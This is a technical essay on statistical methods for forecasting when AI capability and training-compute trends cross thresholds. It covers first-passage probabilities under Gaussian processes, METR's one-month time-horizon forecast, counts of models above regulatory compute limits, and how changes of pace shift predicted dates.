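P(T ≤ t) is the share of all paths, including those that never cross, that have crossed by date t. If 4,000 of 10,000 paths cross by the end of 2029 and 2,000 never cross, the probability of a crossing by then is 40%. Leaving out the 2,000 would wrongly give 50%. The mean crossing date does not exist when some paths never cross, so it is best to report the share that crosses and the dates of those that do. *Inference for sparsely sampled Gauss-Markov processes under outcome-dependent dropout* (2026) does this for tumours in 66 mice, estimating the probability that a tumour reaches 2 cm³ during the study and, separately, the mean time for tumours that reach it. *Gaussian Process Differential Ensembles for Joint Inference on Curves, Derivatives, and Integrals* (2026) applies the same idea to curves sampled from a GP for a motorcycle crash. From about 20 milliseconds into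 the crash, 61% of the sampled curves turn around within the next 5 milliseconds, and the study summarises the rebound distance for those curves only.

Grid spacing matters most for rough paths, because they can rise above the threshold and fall back between two grid dates. For a Brownian deviation with typical AI values, the estimated crossing date is on average about 25 days late with monthly steps and 10 days late with weekly steps.

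### Why forecast bands give the wrong probabilities

A quicker method is to draw the 95% band around the forecast and read off the dates when its upper and lower edges reach the threshold, but the band describes the level on only one date at a time. A path that crosses the threshold in March and is below it again in June has still crossed by June. The probability of having crossed by a date is therefore at least as high as the probability of being above the threshold on that date, and for Brownian motion without a trend it is exactly twice as high.

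The gap can be much larger. Suppose the trend levels off 0.6 doublings below the threshold and deviations have a standard deviation of 0.3. On any given date, the chance of being above the threshold is 2.3%, and the 95% band never reaches it. The chance of crossing within ten years depends on how the deviations on different dates are related:

| Deviations on different dates | Chance of crossing within ten years |
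|---|---|
| Identical on all dates | 2.3% |
| Squared exponential kernel, length scale of six months | about 35% |
| Independent from month to month | 94% |

All three cases have exactly the same band. In *Foundation Model Forecasts*, Perez-Diaz, Loach and colleagues (2025) prove the general result that separate distributions for each date cannot determine the probability of an event that depends on the whole path. They also warn against multiplying the separate chances of staying below the threshold, as in the last row of the table, because this ignores how long high and low stretches last. In their survey of large pretrained forecasting models, two thirds produced only single values or a separate distribution for each date. A forecaster who uses one of those models has to assume how the dates are related before estimating when a series will cross a threshold.

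The quick method works well when the trend is steep and the deviation is smooth, because few paths fall back below the threshold after crossing it. In the invented series from the previous section, the trend climbs 1.9 doublings a year, while the slope of the deviation has a standard deviation of s/ℓ = 0.3/0.5 = 0.6 doublings a year. So the chance that the combined curve is falling on any given date is below 0.1%.

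### True level, measured score and record

The simulation above estimates when the true curve f crosses the threshold, but nobody observes f directly. Evaluators see measured scores, and the public usually focuses on the record, the highest score so far. The curve, the scores and the record can cross the threshold at different times.

On the day f reaches the threshold, a newly measured score is equally likely to land above or below it. The record tends to cross earlier, because it takes only one score above the threshold, and measurement error could produce one for any frontier model tested before that day. Suppose f climbs 1.9 doublings a year and evaluators test one frontier model a month, with independent errors. If the errors have a standard deviation of 0.51 doublings, which is typical of METR's older estimates, the record crosses about two months before f on average. If the standard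 deviation is 0.93, as for Claude Opus 4.6, the record crosses about five months before f.

Other features of the data also change this lead. Long gaps between releases delay the crossing, because no score can pass the threshold until there is a new model to test. Errors that all models share shift the whole series, rather than giving each new model a separate chance to cross early. If the test suite makes every model look one doubling better than it is, measured scores will cross the threshold about half a year early at this pace.

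To forecast the record, the forecaster adds release dates and measurement errors to each simulated path and finds the first score at or above the threshold. The forecast question must define which crossing counts, especially when a score narrowly misses the threshold. METR (2026) advises against caring whether a model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. A 10% lead is 0.14 doublings, or less than a month of progress at 1.9 doublings a year.

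### From a spread in levels to a spread in dates

A simple rule gives the approximate spread in dates without simulation. Let t* be the date on which the trend reaches the threshold u. Near that date, the trend is roughly u + m′(t*)(t − t*), where m′ is its slope. Setting trend plus deviation equal to u gives

T − t* ≈ −g(t*)/m′(t*)

The standard deviation of the crossing date is therefore about the standard deviation of the level divided by the slope.

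In the invented series, the line is 0.1 + 1.9t and the threshold of 167 hours is 7.38 on the log₂ scale. The line crosses it at (7.38 − 0.1)/1.9, or year 3.83. A stationary deviation with s = 0.3 moves the crossing by 0.3/1.9 = 0.16 years, about two months, in either direction.

The same rule gives the delay that a measurement problem would cause. METR (2026) estimates that capping task lengths at 8 hours would lower 50% horizons by 10–15%. This reduction equals 0.15 to 0.23 doublings, which would delay the crossing by four to six weeks at this pace.

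Uncertainty in the slope gives the distribution of crossing dates a longer tail on the late side. The fitted slope has a standard error of 0.18 doublings a year. The line is best determined at the middle of the data, where it passes through a level of 2.0 at year 1. If we hold that point fixed and change the slope by one standard error, the crossing moves from year 3.83 to year 3.59 for a steeper line or year 4.12 for a shallower one. The later date is further from 3.83 because the wait is a distance divided by the slope, so lowering the slope lengthens the wait by more than raising it by the same amount shortens it.

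The rule fails when the slope changes much within the range of plausible dates. Close to a ceiling, the slope can be so low that small deviations move the date a lot. At 0.2 doublings a year, a deviation of 0.3 doublings shifts the crossing by a year and a half, and some paths may never cross. On a curve that bends sharply upward, the dates bunch together instead. The rule also fails if deviations are steep enough to make paths repeatedly rise above the threshold and fall back below it, as in the plateau example.

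### The formula for a Brownian deviation

If the trend is a known straight line and the deviation is Brownian motion, there is an exact formula for the crossing date. Let d be the distance from the current level to the threshold, v the slope of the trend, and σ the size of the random steps (here not the measurement noise). The waiting time then has the density

g(t) = d / √(2πσ²t³) · exp(−(d − vt)² / (2σ²t))

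This is the inverse Gaussian distribution. Its mean is d/v and its variance is dσ²/v³. The mean does not depend on σ, because larger steps make some paths cross sooner and others later.

In the invented series, the last score is 3.7 at year 2, so the threshold is d = 3.68 doublings away. With v = 1.9 doublings per year and σ = 0.5 doublings per square root of a year, the mean wait is 1.94 years and the standard deviation is 0.37 years. The mean crossing date is year 3.94, slightly later than the line's crossing at 3.83, because the last score was 0.2 doublings below the line and, under Brownian motion, that gap is not expected to close.

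The distribution has a longer tail on the late side. Its median is year 3.90, and its 95% interval is year 3.32 to year 4.75. Reading the interval off the forecast band would give 3.34 to 4.80, so in this case the quick method is off by less than three weeks at either end. The rule for converting levels to dates gives exactly the right standard deviation here. After 1.94 years, the level has a standard deviation of 0.5 × √1.94 = 0.70, and dividing that by 1.9 gives 0.37 years.

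The formula also shows how much the forecast relies on the trend. If v were zero, every path would still cross eventually, but the mean wait would be infinite and only 2% of paths would cross within ten years.

The formula extends to only some other kernels. For a Gauss–Markov process, in which the future depends on the past only through the current level, *Inference for sparsely sampled Gauss-Markov processes* finds the density by solving an integral equation numerically. A GP with a squared exponential kernel is not Markov, so simulation is the practical choice.

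### Which uncertainty matters most

The table repeats the calculation for a much more distant threshold, 125 years of work, which the invented line reaches at year 9.4. Each row changes only one thing.

| Source of uncertainty | Effect on the 167-hour date | Effect on the 125-year date |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary deviation, s = 0.3 | ±0.16 years | ±0.16 years |
| One standard error of the slope | −0.24 or +0.29 years | −0.7 or +0.9 years |
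| Brownian deviation, σ = 0.5 | ±0.37 years | ±0.72 years |
| Threshold higher or lower by a factor of two | ±0.53 years | ±0.53 years |

As with levels, the effect of a stationary deviation stays the same for more distant thresholds, while that of an uncertain slope grows fastest. For the 125-year threshold, the slope matters about five times as much as the stationary deviation, and the shape of the trend curve can matter more than anything in the table.

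In a full model, the rows are not independent alternatives. If the deviation is Brownian, it also affected the past scores, so the slope estimated from those scores is less certain. With two years of noiseless data and σ = 0.5, the standard error of the slope is 0.35 instead of 0.18. When the forecast horizon equals the length of the data, the uncertain slope adds as much variance as all the future steps together. The two lengths are nearly equal here, since the wait is 1.94 years and the data cover two years. The combined standard deviation of the date is about half a year, compared with 0.37 years if the slope were known.

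The stationary model's spread also widens when the forecaster estimates the slope and the deviation together. The standard deviation of the date rises to about 0.4 years, compared with 0.16 years from the deviation alone.

### METR's date for one-month tasks

METR's 2025 paper *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* used a trend line, without a GP, to estimate when AI would reach a 167-hour time horizon. For each source of noise, METR randomly changed the data 10,000 times and found the crossing date that each changed dataset implied. It resampled the tasks, the AI models' attempts and the set of models. It also multiplied task lengths by random factors based on the spread in people's times, and varied choices in the fitting procedure, such as how much weight to give large families of similar tasks.

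The central estimate was mid-2029, and the 80% interval was about two years wide. The paper's discussion gives the interval as mid-2028 to mid-2030, but its introduction gives the end as mid-2031. At METR's doubling time of 207 days, the time horizon doubles 3.5 times in two years, growing by a factor of about 11. When METR (2026) later moved to version 1.1 of its test suite, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days, partly because METR kept its old estimates for the three earliest models.

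In effect, METR's procedure samples the trend's coefficients but not a path around the trend. Adding a path with a Brownian deviation of 0.5 doublings per square root of a year would have widened the 80% interval from two years to about two and a half. A path with a stationary deviation of 0.3 would hardly have changed it.

The choice of period mattered far more. Using only the models from 2024 and 2025, METR put about half the probability in late 2026 or 2027. The faster trend from those years looks closer to what happened. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that this length doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would grow from 40 hours in late November 2026 to the 167-hour threshold in 2.1 doublings, crossing it around the start of July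 2027, a year before METR's long-run interval begins.

### When the threshold is uncertain

METR gives two reasons for choosing one month. The first comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who wrote that an AI able to outperform most knowledgeable people given a month for a task would be better than people at writing large software applications, founding startups and making scientific discoveries. The second is that new employees often start to produce economic value after about a month, once they have learned enough about the company. Both reasons support a threshold of roughly this size, but neither explains why it should be 167 hours rather than 80 or 300. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* raises the more basic problem that a fixed success rate of 50% is unrelated to how reliable people are, so it is unclear which horizon would count as human level.

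The forecaster can draw a new threshold, on the logarithmic scale, in each round of the simulation. If the threshold is independent of the path and the trend is roughly straight, the threshold's variance adds to the variance of the level. Drawing the threshold at random is appropriate when it stands in for another ability, such as doing a month of a company's research. If the question is only when METR's measured horizon will reach 167 hours, the threshold is exact.

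The crossing date is uncertain partly because the length of a task depends on who does it. METR gave contractors several issues from its own code repository and compared their times with the maintainers'. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long, and AI performance fitted their times better. A month of work for a maintainer could therefore be 5 to 18 months on the contractors' scale. That raises the threshold by 2.3 to 4.2 doublings, which delays the crossing by 9 to 17 months at four months per doubling. The range comes from very few tasks, so it is only a rough guide.

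OpenAI's internal data suggest an even longer delay. The company estimates that from March to October 2026, its agents' success rate rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. If we fit METR's logistic curve to the two rates for each month, the 50% horizon grows from about 0.8 hours to 2.2 hours, doubling every five months. At that rate, it would reach 167 hours around May 2029, whereas the 32-hour horizon on METR's scale would reach 167 hours in September 2027.

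The result is much less favourable at 80% success, where the same two fits give a horizon of about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. These values are very uncertain because they lie far outside the range of the tasks. However, *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* also finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than in extrapolations of METR's chart. A higher required success rate can therefore change the trend's slope as well as its starting level, so a forecaster should fit a separate trend for it instead of moving the 50% date by a fixed number of months.

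### Batteries as a test case

The AI frontier crosses a given threshold only once, so nobody can test a method for predicting the crossing date against many examples. Battery engineers face the same problem with a falling curve when they predict a cell's end of life, the point at which its capacity first drops below a set level. They can test their methods on many examples because laboratories have charged and discharged many cells until they wore out.

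Richardson, Osborne and Howey (2017), in *Gaussian process regression for forecasting battery state of health*, used GPs to predict when a battery cell would reach the end of its life. They gave the model the cell's capacity up to some point, made a prediction, and repeated this with more and more of the data. This tests the whole series of forecasts a user would have seen, not just the forecast from one favourable starting point.

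The researchers first used a constant prior mean. With little data, this GP predicted an end of life that was much too late, and then one that was much too early. They read their intervals off the forecast bands, and sometimes the upper band never dropped to the end-of-life level, so the latest plausible date was infinite. Simulating whole paths would instead have given the share of paths that did not cross that level.

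They then compared three models on the cell that departed most from the usual exponential decline:

- an exponential trend with a GP for the deviation;
- the same trend with only independent noise around it;
- a GP with a prior mean of zero.

After about 60 cycles, the cell's capacity stopped falling for a while. The GP without a trend predicted that capacity would recover, which put the end of life far too late. Both models with the exponential trend correctly predicted further decline and had lower overall errors in the end-of-life date. Adding the GP to the exponential let the model follow departures from the trend. Without the GP, the model had to treat every departure as noise, so its noise estimate became too large.

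But both models with a trend were overconfident. Their intervals missed the true end of life for most of the starting points tested, and the uncertainty sometimes shrank as the cycle number rose, mainly in the model without the GP. Richardson and colleagues conclude that the exponential was not quite the right shape for this cell. Another likely cause is that they used only the best-fitting trend and kernel parameters, which leaves out uncertainty about the slope.

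The best predictions in the study used data from other cells. For one cell, the researchers combined its early data with data from the full life of a second cell that had gone through similar use. The error was almost four times as large with one choice of second cell as with the other. When they included both of these second cells, the model gave more weight to the one that resembled the target and predicted better than with either alone.

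## Forecasts built on training compute

AI forecasters use training compute in two ways. Some predict compute, because it determines which models are regulated by law. Others predict capability from compute instead of from the calendar date, so a shortage of chips or money delays the predicted crossing date. The published forecasts discussed here extend trends and do not use Gaussian processes.

### How many models will pass a legal threshold

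The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In the United States, the Biden administration proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ in its AI Diffusion Framework. A regulator needs to know when the first model will pass such a threshold and how many will follow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast the number of models up to 2028 with a simulation that repeats these steps 1,000 times:

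1. Draw a growth rate for all the compute used for AI. The median is about 4.1 times a year, which gives three quarters of the weight to a published forecast of 3.4 and one quarter to the historical rate of 6.3.
2. Set aside 40% of the compute in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028, for training models that companies release. The rest goes to serving users, experiments and other work.
3. Draw the share of this training compute that the largest single run uses, between 5% and 50%. This fixes the size of the largest run.
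4. Divide the training compute among models of different sizes.
5. Fill each size range with randomly drawn models until its compute is used up, then count the models above each threshold.

Step 4 relies on a pattern in Epoch AI's database of notable models from 2017 to 2023. If r is a model's size as a fraction of the year's largest, models of size r or smaller received a share of training compute close to r^k, with k between 0.9 and 1.1. When k is 1, models within a factor of ten of the largest receive 90% of the compute, those in the next factor of ten receive 9%, and so on.

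The table gives the median number of models released by the end of each year, with 90% intervals in brackets.

| Operations | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10²⁵ | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10²⁶ | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| Above 10²⁷ | 0 (0–0) | 2 (0–5) | 10 (1–20) | 27 (9–56) |
| Above 10²⁸ | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 0 (0–0) | 3 (0–8) |

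These counts also give a forecast of when each threshold is first crossed, because the count rises above zero at that point. In the simulation, the first model above 10²⁷ probably arrives in 2026 and almost certainly arrives by the end of 2027.

The number of new models above 10²⁵ rises every year, from 22 in 2025 to 48 in 2028 if we subtract successive medians. We can see why from step 4. Let M be the size of the largest run and s its share of the year's training compute, and set k to 1. Equal slices of model size then receive equal compute, so a slice at half the size holds twice as many models. Adding up the slices from a threshold u to M gives

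new models above u = (1/s) ln(M/u)

If M grows by the same factor every year, its logarithm and the number of new models each rise by a constant amount per year. The cumulative count therefore grows roughly with the square of time, faster than a straight line but slower than an exponential. With the median share of 16% and growth of 4.1 times a year, the formula gives about nine more new models each year than the year before. In the published medians, that yearly increase is eight to ten.

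For a threshold that moves with the frontier, such as one tenth of the largest run, M/u is always ten. The formula then gives 2.3/s, or about 15 models a year, however large the largest run becomes. Kumar and Manning's simulation gives medians of 14 to 16. The uncertainty in this count comes mostly from s, the largest run's share of training compute. The formula gives about five models if that share is half and 46 if it is a twentieth.

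The forecast for low thresholds depends more on models that are missing from the data. Small models often fail to meet the database's criteria for notability, such as 1,000 citations or a training cost above $1 million. To test the effect, Kumar and Manning lowered k to between 0.5 and 0.7, which shifts compute towards smaller models. The median number of models above 10²⁵ at the end of 2028 rose from 165 to 359, well outside the original 90% interval. When they changed the weights on the two growth rates instead, the median stayed between 150 and 195.

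The researchers also ran the model on 2020 to 2023, and all 24 observed counts fell inside its 90% intervals. This is weaker support than it seems, because they had chosen the parameter ranges from data that included those years.

### Counts since the forecast

Epoch AI's published list of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations has 33 entries and ends around the middle of 2025. Kumar and Manning's medians rise from 23 at the end of 2024 to 45 a year later, so a straight line between them gives 34 in mid-2025. The close match is partly luck, since Epoch AI found another 22 models that it thought were probably below the threshold but could not rule out.

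The list has two models above 10²⁶ FLOP, xAI's Grok-3 at 4.6 × 10²⁶ and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, whose estimate of 1.5 × 10²⁶ is speculative. Grok 4, which Epoch AI estimates at about 5 × 10²⁶, brings the count to three. That is the bottom of the forecast interval for the end of 2025, but several months of releases were still to come.

Nobody can yet check the forecast of 12 to 38 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of 2026, because there appears to be no complete public count. Developers publish few training details, so Epoch AI often has to infer compute from benchmark scores. When it tested this method on models with known compute, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, which is about six months of growth at the recent pace. It does not use the method for reasoning models, because they also use a lot of compute when they answer.

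Extrapolating from the largest known training run would have given a poor forecast of the next threshold. Grok-3 came out in February 2025, and fivefold annual growth from its level would have reached 10²⁷ FLOP around August 2025. Epoch AI's overview still lists Grok 4, which is below that threshold, as the largest known run. Companies may have kept larger runs secret or used their compute for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies use a lot of compute for experiments that compare training methods. Grok 4 was trained on more data than any earlier model but was not clearly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

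Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) starts with the largest training run, which it projects from spending on hardware, performance per dollar and the length of the run. It then draws the year's other models from the historical spread of sizes relative to the largest. Its median forecasts are about 10 models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2026, 30 by the start of 2027 and 80 by the start of 2028, all higher than Kumar and Manning's 7, 24 and 47. For the start of 2027, its conservative and aggressive scenarios give 10 and 80. The few models known to be above the threshold in mid-2025 fit the lower half of that range better, but there could be several more whose training compute is undisclosed.

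### Compute in place of the calendar

A trend fitted to dates continues at the same pace even if developers stop buying chips. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, instead made the growth of the time horizon depend on the growth of compute. Let h be the 50% time horizon, C the compute used for training, E the compute used for research experiments, and A the efficiency of algorithms. Their model has two parts:

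h ∝ (AC)^γ

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−b) E^λ

In the first equation, better algorithms are equivalent to more training compute. The second is a standard economic model of research, in which more experiments produce faster progress and a positive b makes new ideas harder to find as A rises. Dividing the second equation by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ/A^b. If that rate is to stay constant, A^b must grow as fast as E^λ, so A grows λ/b times as fast as E. When training and experimental compute grow together, the result is

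growth of h = γ(1 + λ/b) × growth of compute

where growth means the rate of change of the logarithm. Halving the growth of compute therefore halves the growth of the time horizon. The reason is that compute counts twice, once in training and once in the experiments that improve algorithms.

The logarithms of training compute and of the time horizon both rose in nearly straight lines from 2019 to 2025, so past trends alone cannot confirm this. The post *10x more training compute = 5x greater task length (kind of)* found that models with ten times the training compute had horizons about 5 times as long, or 3.2 times as long when it used only four GPT models. The later models also had better algorithms, so the comparison does not separate the effect of compute from the effect of algorithms.

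Whitfill and colleagues tried to separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms using Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two families whose models differ in size but share algorithms. On a log-log scale, a single slope relating compute to time horizon explained 91% of the variation in horizon left after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks, and 95% after a correction for models with an inefficient balance of size and training data. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon 2.8 times as long. The test covers a ten-thousandfold range of compute but only two families, and most of the horizons came from benchmark scores rather than METR's own tasks.

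### Where the seven-year delay comes from

Whitfill and colleagues projected compute from OpenAI's reported spending plans to 2030. In their projection, compute grows at about its historical rate until roughly 2028, then more slowly. On this path, a one-month horizon at 50% success arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than on the simple trend.

The delay is longer at 80% because more of the distance remains when the slowdown starts. If growth falls to a third of its former rate, each remaining year of progress on the old trend takes three years, which adds two years of delay. METR's original 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than its 50% horizons, which puts them 14 to 18 months behind at seven months per doubling. This gap adds 2.3 to 3 years to the delay, close to the three-year difference in the published forecast.

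The result assumes, among other things, that human or AI research labour does not limit algorithmic progress, since only experimental compute appears in the second equation. This excludes a software-only singularity, in which AI improves algorithms faster and faster without more compute. In a version where human labour matters and OpenAI's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving compute growth cut the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. If compute had been growing fivefold a year, effective research labour in that version would have to grow about eightfold a year to cancel the effect of the slowdown completely. No company hires that fast, but AI systems that do research might supply the labour.

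The other important assumption is the power law. The Llama and Qwen results level off slightly at the top, and a curve that bends down fits them a little better. When Whitfill and colleagues used that curve, the delay for a one-week horizon at 50% success grew from two years to seven. The results from these few models are compatible with both curves, so the existence of a delay is much more certain than its length.

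### What 2026 data add

OpenAI's compute has followed the assumed path so far. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that it was equivalent to 103,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023, 386,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. The company has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025. No slowdown was expected before 2028, so these figures can't test the seven-year delay.

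The proportional rule, which says the time horizon grows at the same rate as compute, has done worse against recent measurements. In Whitfill and colleagues' data, OpenAI's compute and time horizon did grow at nearly the same rate. If compute quadruples every year, the rule predicts that the horizon will too, doubling every six months. But METR's doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023 means the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, and the 3.6 months that Faisal reports for the latest models would mean tenfold. The mismatch is larger for research compute, which grew more slowly than total compute because OpenAI used a higher share of its compute to serve users in 2025 than in 2024.

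Epoch AI dates the acceleration in METR's horizons to October 2024 and notes that it roughly coincides with the rise of reasoning models. A new training method can raise the capability achieved with a given amount of compute, which would appear in the model as a jump in A that experimental compute did not cause. More recently, AI may have begun to supply the missing research labour. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from METR's investigation of Anthropic that AI labour has probably doubled the pace of progress there.

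Compute can also raise capability in steps. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by 0.022 per year before February 2026 and by 0.156 per year afterwards. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, the company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and partly to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, forum user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then caught up quickly with the compute it had accumulated. If so, OpenAI's total compute grew smoothly while the compute used to train its base models did not, and a forecast based on the total would have been too high before 2026 and too low just after.

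Faster progress since 2024 shortens the predicted delay even if compute slows down. Suppose the 50% horizon was 32 hours in mid-November 2026 and the 80% horizon was a fifth of that, 6.4 hours. A one-month horizon at 80% is then 4.7 doublings away. If growth slows to a third of its previous rate at the start of 2028, the delay is about 11 months for a doubling time of four months and 39 months for a doubling time of seven months. A seven-year delay now looks too long, unless returns to compute fall at the high end.

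### Putting an uncertain compute path into the GP

A GP can take compute as its input instead of time. Let x(t) be the base-2 logarithm of a company's research compute at date t. The capability at that date is

f(t) = m(x(t)) + g(x(t)), with m(x) = a + cx

The kernel of g now measures distance in doublings of compute. A deviation with a length scale of one tenfold increase lasts about 1.4 years when compute grows fivefold a year, and 2.5 years when it grows 2.5-fold a year. For any fixed compute path, f is still a GP over time, with covariance k(x(t), x(t′)). If the growth rate of compute changes, f is no longer stationary in time, which suits a forecaster who expects a slowdown.

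The compute path is also uncertain, so each round of the simulation draws a path x(t) and a capability curve over x, then finds the date when capability reaches the threshold. If the threshold is 4.7 doublings of the horizon away and each doubling of compute doubles the horizon, the crossing is 2.4 years away when compute grows fourfold a year and 3.6 years away when it grows 2.5-fold. A capability curve half a doubling below the trend adds three months on the fast path and four and a half on the slow one, where the company needs longer to buy the extra compute.

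If the two paths are equally likely and deviations in capability have a standard deviation of half a doubling, the crossing date has a standard deviation of about 0.68 years. Uncertainty about compute alone would give 0.60 years. A forecaster who assumes a single compute path would get only 0.25 years on the fast path or 0.38 on the slow one, leaving out most of the uncertainty in this example.

Adding calendar time as a second input covers the disagreement about what drives progress:

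m = a + cx(t) + dt

This reduces to Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule when d = 0, and to the ordinary trend over time, which ignores any slowdown in compute, when c = 0. Because x and t have risen together, the data constrain the combined growth far better than the split between c and d, so the forecaster needs a prior on the share of past progress that would not have happened without more compute. In the version with human labour, that share is about 90%.

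Forecasts should also account for errors in the compute estimates. If horizons grow fivefold for each tenfold increase in compute, misestimating a model's compute by a factor of 2.2 shifts its expected horizon by a factor of 1.7. Treating compute as exact also tends to make the fitted slope too shallow, because random errors spread the points out along the compute axis.

### Why the growth of compute has to slow

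Epoch AI found that the compute of frontier models grew 5.3 times a year from 2010 to May 2024. It also tried an acceleration, a break and hyperbolic growth, and none was reliably better than a simple exponential. The latest estimates remain close to that rate:

| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× |
| Cost of training them | 3.5× |
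| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Length of frontier training runs, since 2020 | 1.4× |

The first four figures come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, and the last from another Epoch AI analysis. Multiplying the growth in cost by the growth in performance per dollar gives 5.2, so spending accounts for most of the rise in training compute. If OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget kept tripling every year, it would reach about $4 trillion in 2030. Training compute can stay on a straight line on a log scale only if spending keeps growing exponentially like this, because chips improve too slowly to make up for slower spending growth.

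Chip production also limits how fast compute can grow. If a company quadruples its compute every year while new capacity worldwide grows 2.5-fold, its share grows by about 60% a year. Starting from 10%, it would need all of the world's new capacity in less than five years. Epoch AI notes that the leading companies still use only part of the world's AI compute, so they can outgrow the total for now. Once they hold most of it, they can grow only as fast as production. Capital spending on AI is already close to $1 trillion a year. Under the proportional rule, if growth fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, a four-month doubling time would lengthen to six months.

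Power may run short first. In its 2025 forecast of model counts, Epoch AI calculated that its median scenario would need about 1 gigawatt for training in 2026 and 50 gigawatts in 2030, roughly half the power it expected AI data centers to have by then. An earlier version would have needed even more power, so Epoch AI lowered the assumed cost of the largest cluster in 2030 from about $300 billion to $200 billion. It also assumed that investment would grow by only 20% a year after 2030.

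Training runs cannot keep getting longer either. Beyond about nine months, a developer does better to start later with improved chips and algorithms. Epoch AI expects runs to reach that length around 2027, with a 90% interval from 2025 to 2029. Longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4 to the fivefold annual growth in training compute. Without that factor, growth would fall to about 3.6 times a year, unless developers used more chips to compensate.

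If these limits slow the growth of training compute, a stationary GP around a straight line in log compute would predict a return to the old line, which makes the crossing date too early. The prior mean should instead bend at an uncertain date, from about fivefold growth towards the growth rate of chip production or lower. Construction plans help forecast the first part of the path. A gigawatt-scale data center takes about two years to build, so most of the large sites that will open by late 2028 should already be under construction or close to it. The path after that depends on investment decisions that companies have yet to make.

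## When the pace of progress changes

Data centers take years to build, so forecasters get some warning of a compute slowdown, but other changes of pace come without warning. A GP around a trend line assumes that the line keeps its slope after the last observation, that deviations from the line have the same size and correlation at all dates, and that the curve is smooth. The slope of AI progress has changed at least once since 2019, and recent data put the other two assumptions in doubt.

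### What each failure does to the date

Suppose again that the best time horizon is 32 hours in mid-November 2026 and doubles every four months. The trend then reaches the 167-hour threshold in 9.5 months and the 125-year threshold in 52 months. The table shows how three changes would move those dates.

| Change | 167-hour date | 125-year date |
|---|---|---|
| Pace doubles three months from now | 3.3 months earlier | 24 months earlier |
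| One-off jump of one doubling before the crossing | 4 months earlier | 4 months earlier |
| Deviations grow from s = 0.3 to s = 0.6 | spread grows from ±1.2 to ±2.4 months | spread grows from ±1.2 to ±2.4 months |

A change in the trend's slope causes the largest error in a distant forecast, because its effect accumulates until the crossing. A jump moves every later crossing date by the same amount. Larger deviations from the trend widen the spread of forecast dates but hardly move its centre.

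A change in how long deviations from the trend last mainly affects forecasts for near thresholds. If the newest model scores one doubling above this trend, and the score is measured without noise, the crossing of 167 hours comes 1.7 months earlier when the length scale is six months and 3.9 months earlier when it is two years. A forecaster who learned the length scale from an earlier period could therefore misjudge how much sooner a current lead will bring the crossing.

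A GP with a smooth kernel can forecast badly after a sudden jump in capability. With a squared exponential kernel, a length scale of one year and s = 0.5, the deviation from the trend changes by about 0.04 doublings in a typical month, so the model gives almost no probability to a sudden jump of a whole doubling. If one happens anyway, the GP fits it as momentum or measurement error. Suppose two noiseless scores are three months apart, the first on the trend and the second one doubling above it. The GP extrapolates the rise, and its central forecast for nine months after the second score is 2.8 doublings above the trend. If s is one doubling and each score has a measurement error of half a doubling, the GP instead attributes half the jump to noise. If progress simply continues from the new level, the first forecast puts the threshold crossing far too early and the second puts it too late.

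### The break of April 2024

The clearest change of slope appears on the joint scale that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* builds from 38 benchmarks. The researchers fitted two joined straight lines to the frontier models and estimated the date of the join from the data. The lines meet in April 2024, when the slope rises from 0.352 units a year to 0.689, a factor of 1.95. With the study's conversion to time horizons, the doubling time falls from 6.4 months to 3.3, so going from 32 hours to 167 takes 8 months instead of 15.

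The researchers tested how quickly this method detects such a change by simulating benchmark scores with a known acceleration. With moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace within two to three months when all models sped up. Noise had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long.

The method also detected accelerations in simulated data with a constant pace. These false alarms occurred 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the period observed. If a forecaster gives a 20% probability to a recent doubling of the pace, and the method would certainly detect one, an alarm raises that probability to only 40%. The researchers recommend using the method to prompt further investigation. The break in the real data was 1.95 times, just below their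 cutoff of two.

A comment under *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* objects that a piecewise fit to METR's time horizons would beat a single line even if the trend had not changed, because it has an extra parameter. Epoch AI's test on held-out data favoured separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models, which is stronger evidence of a change.

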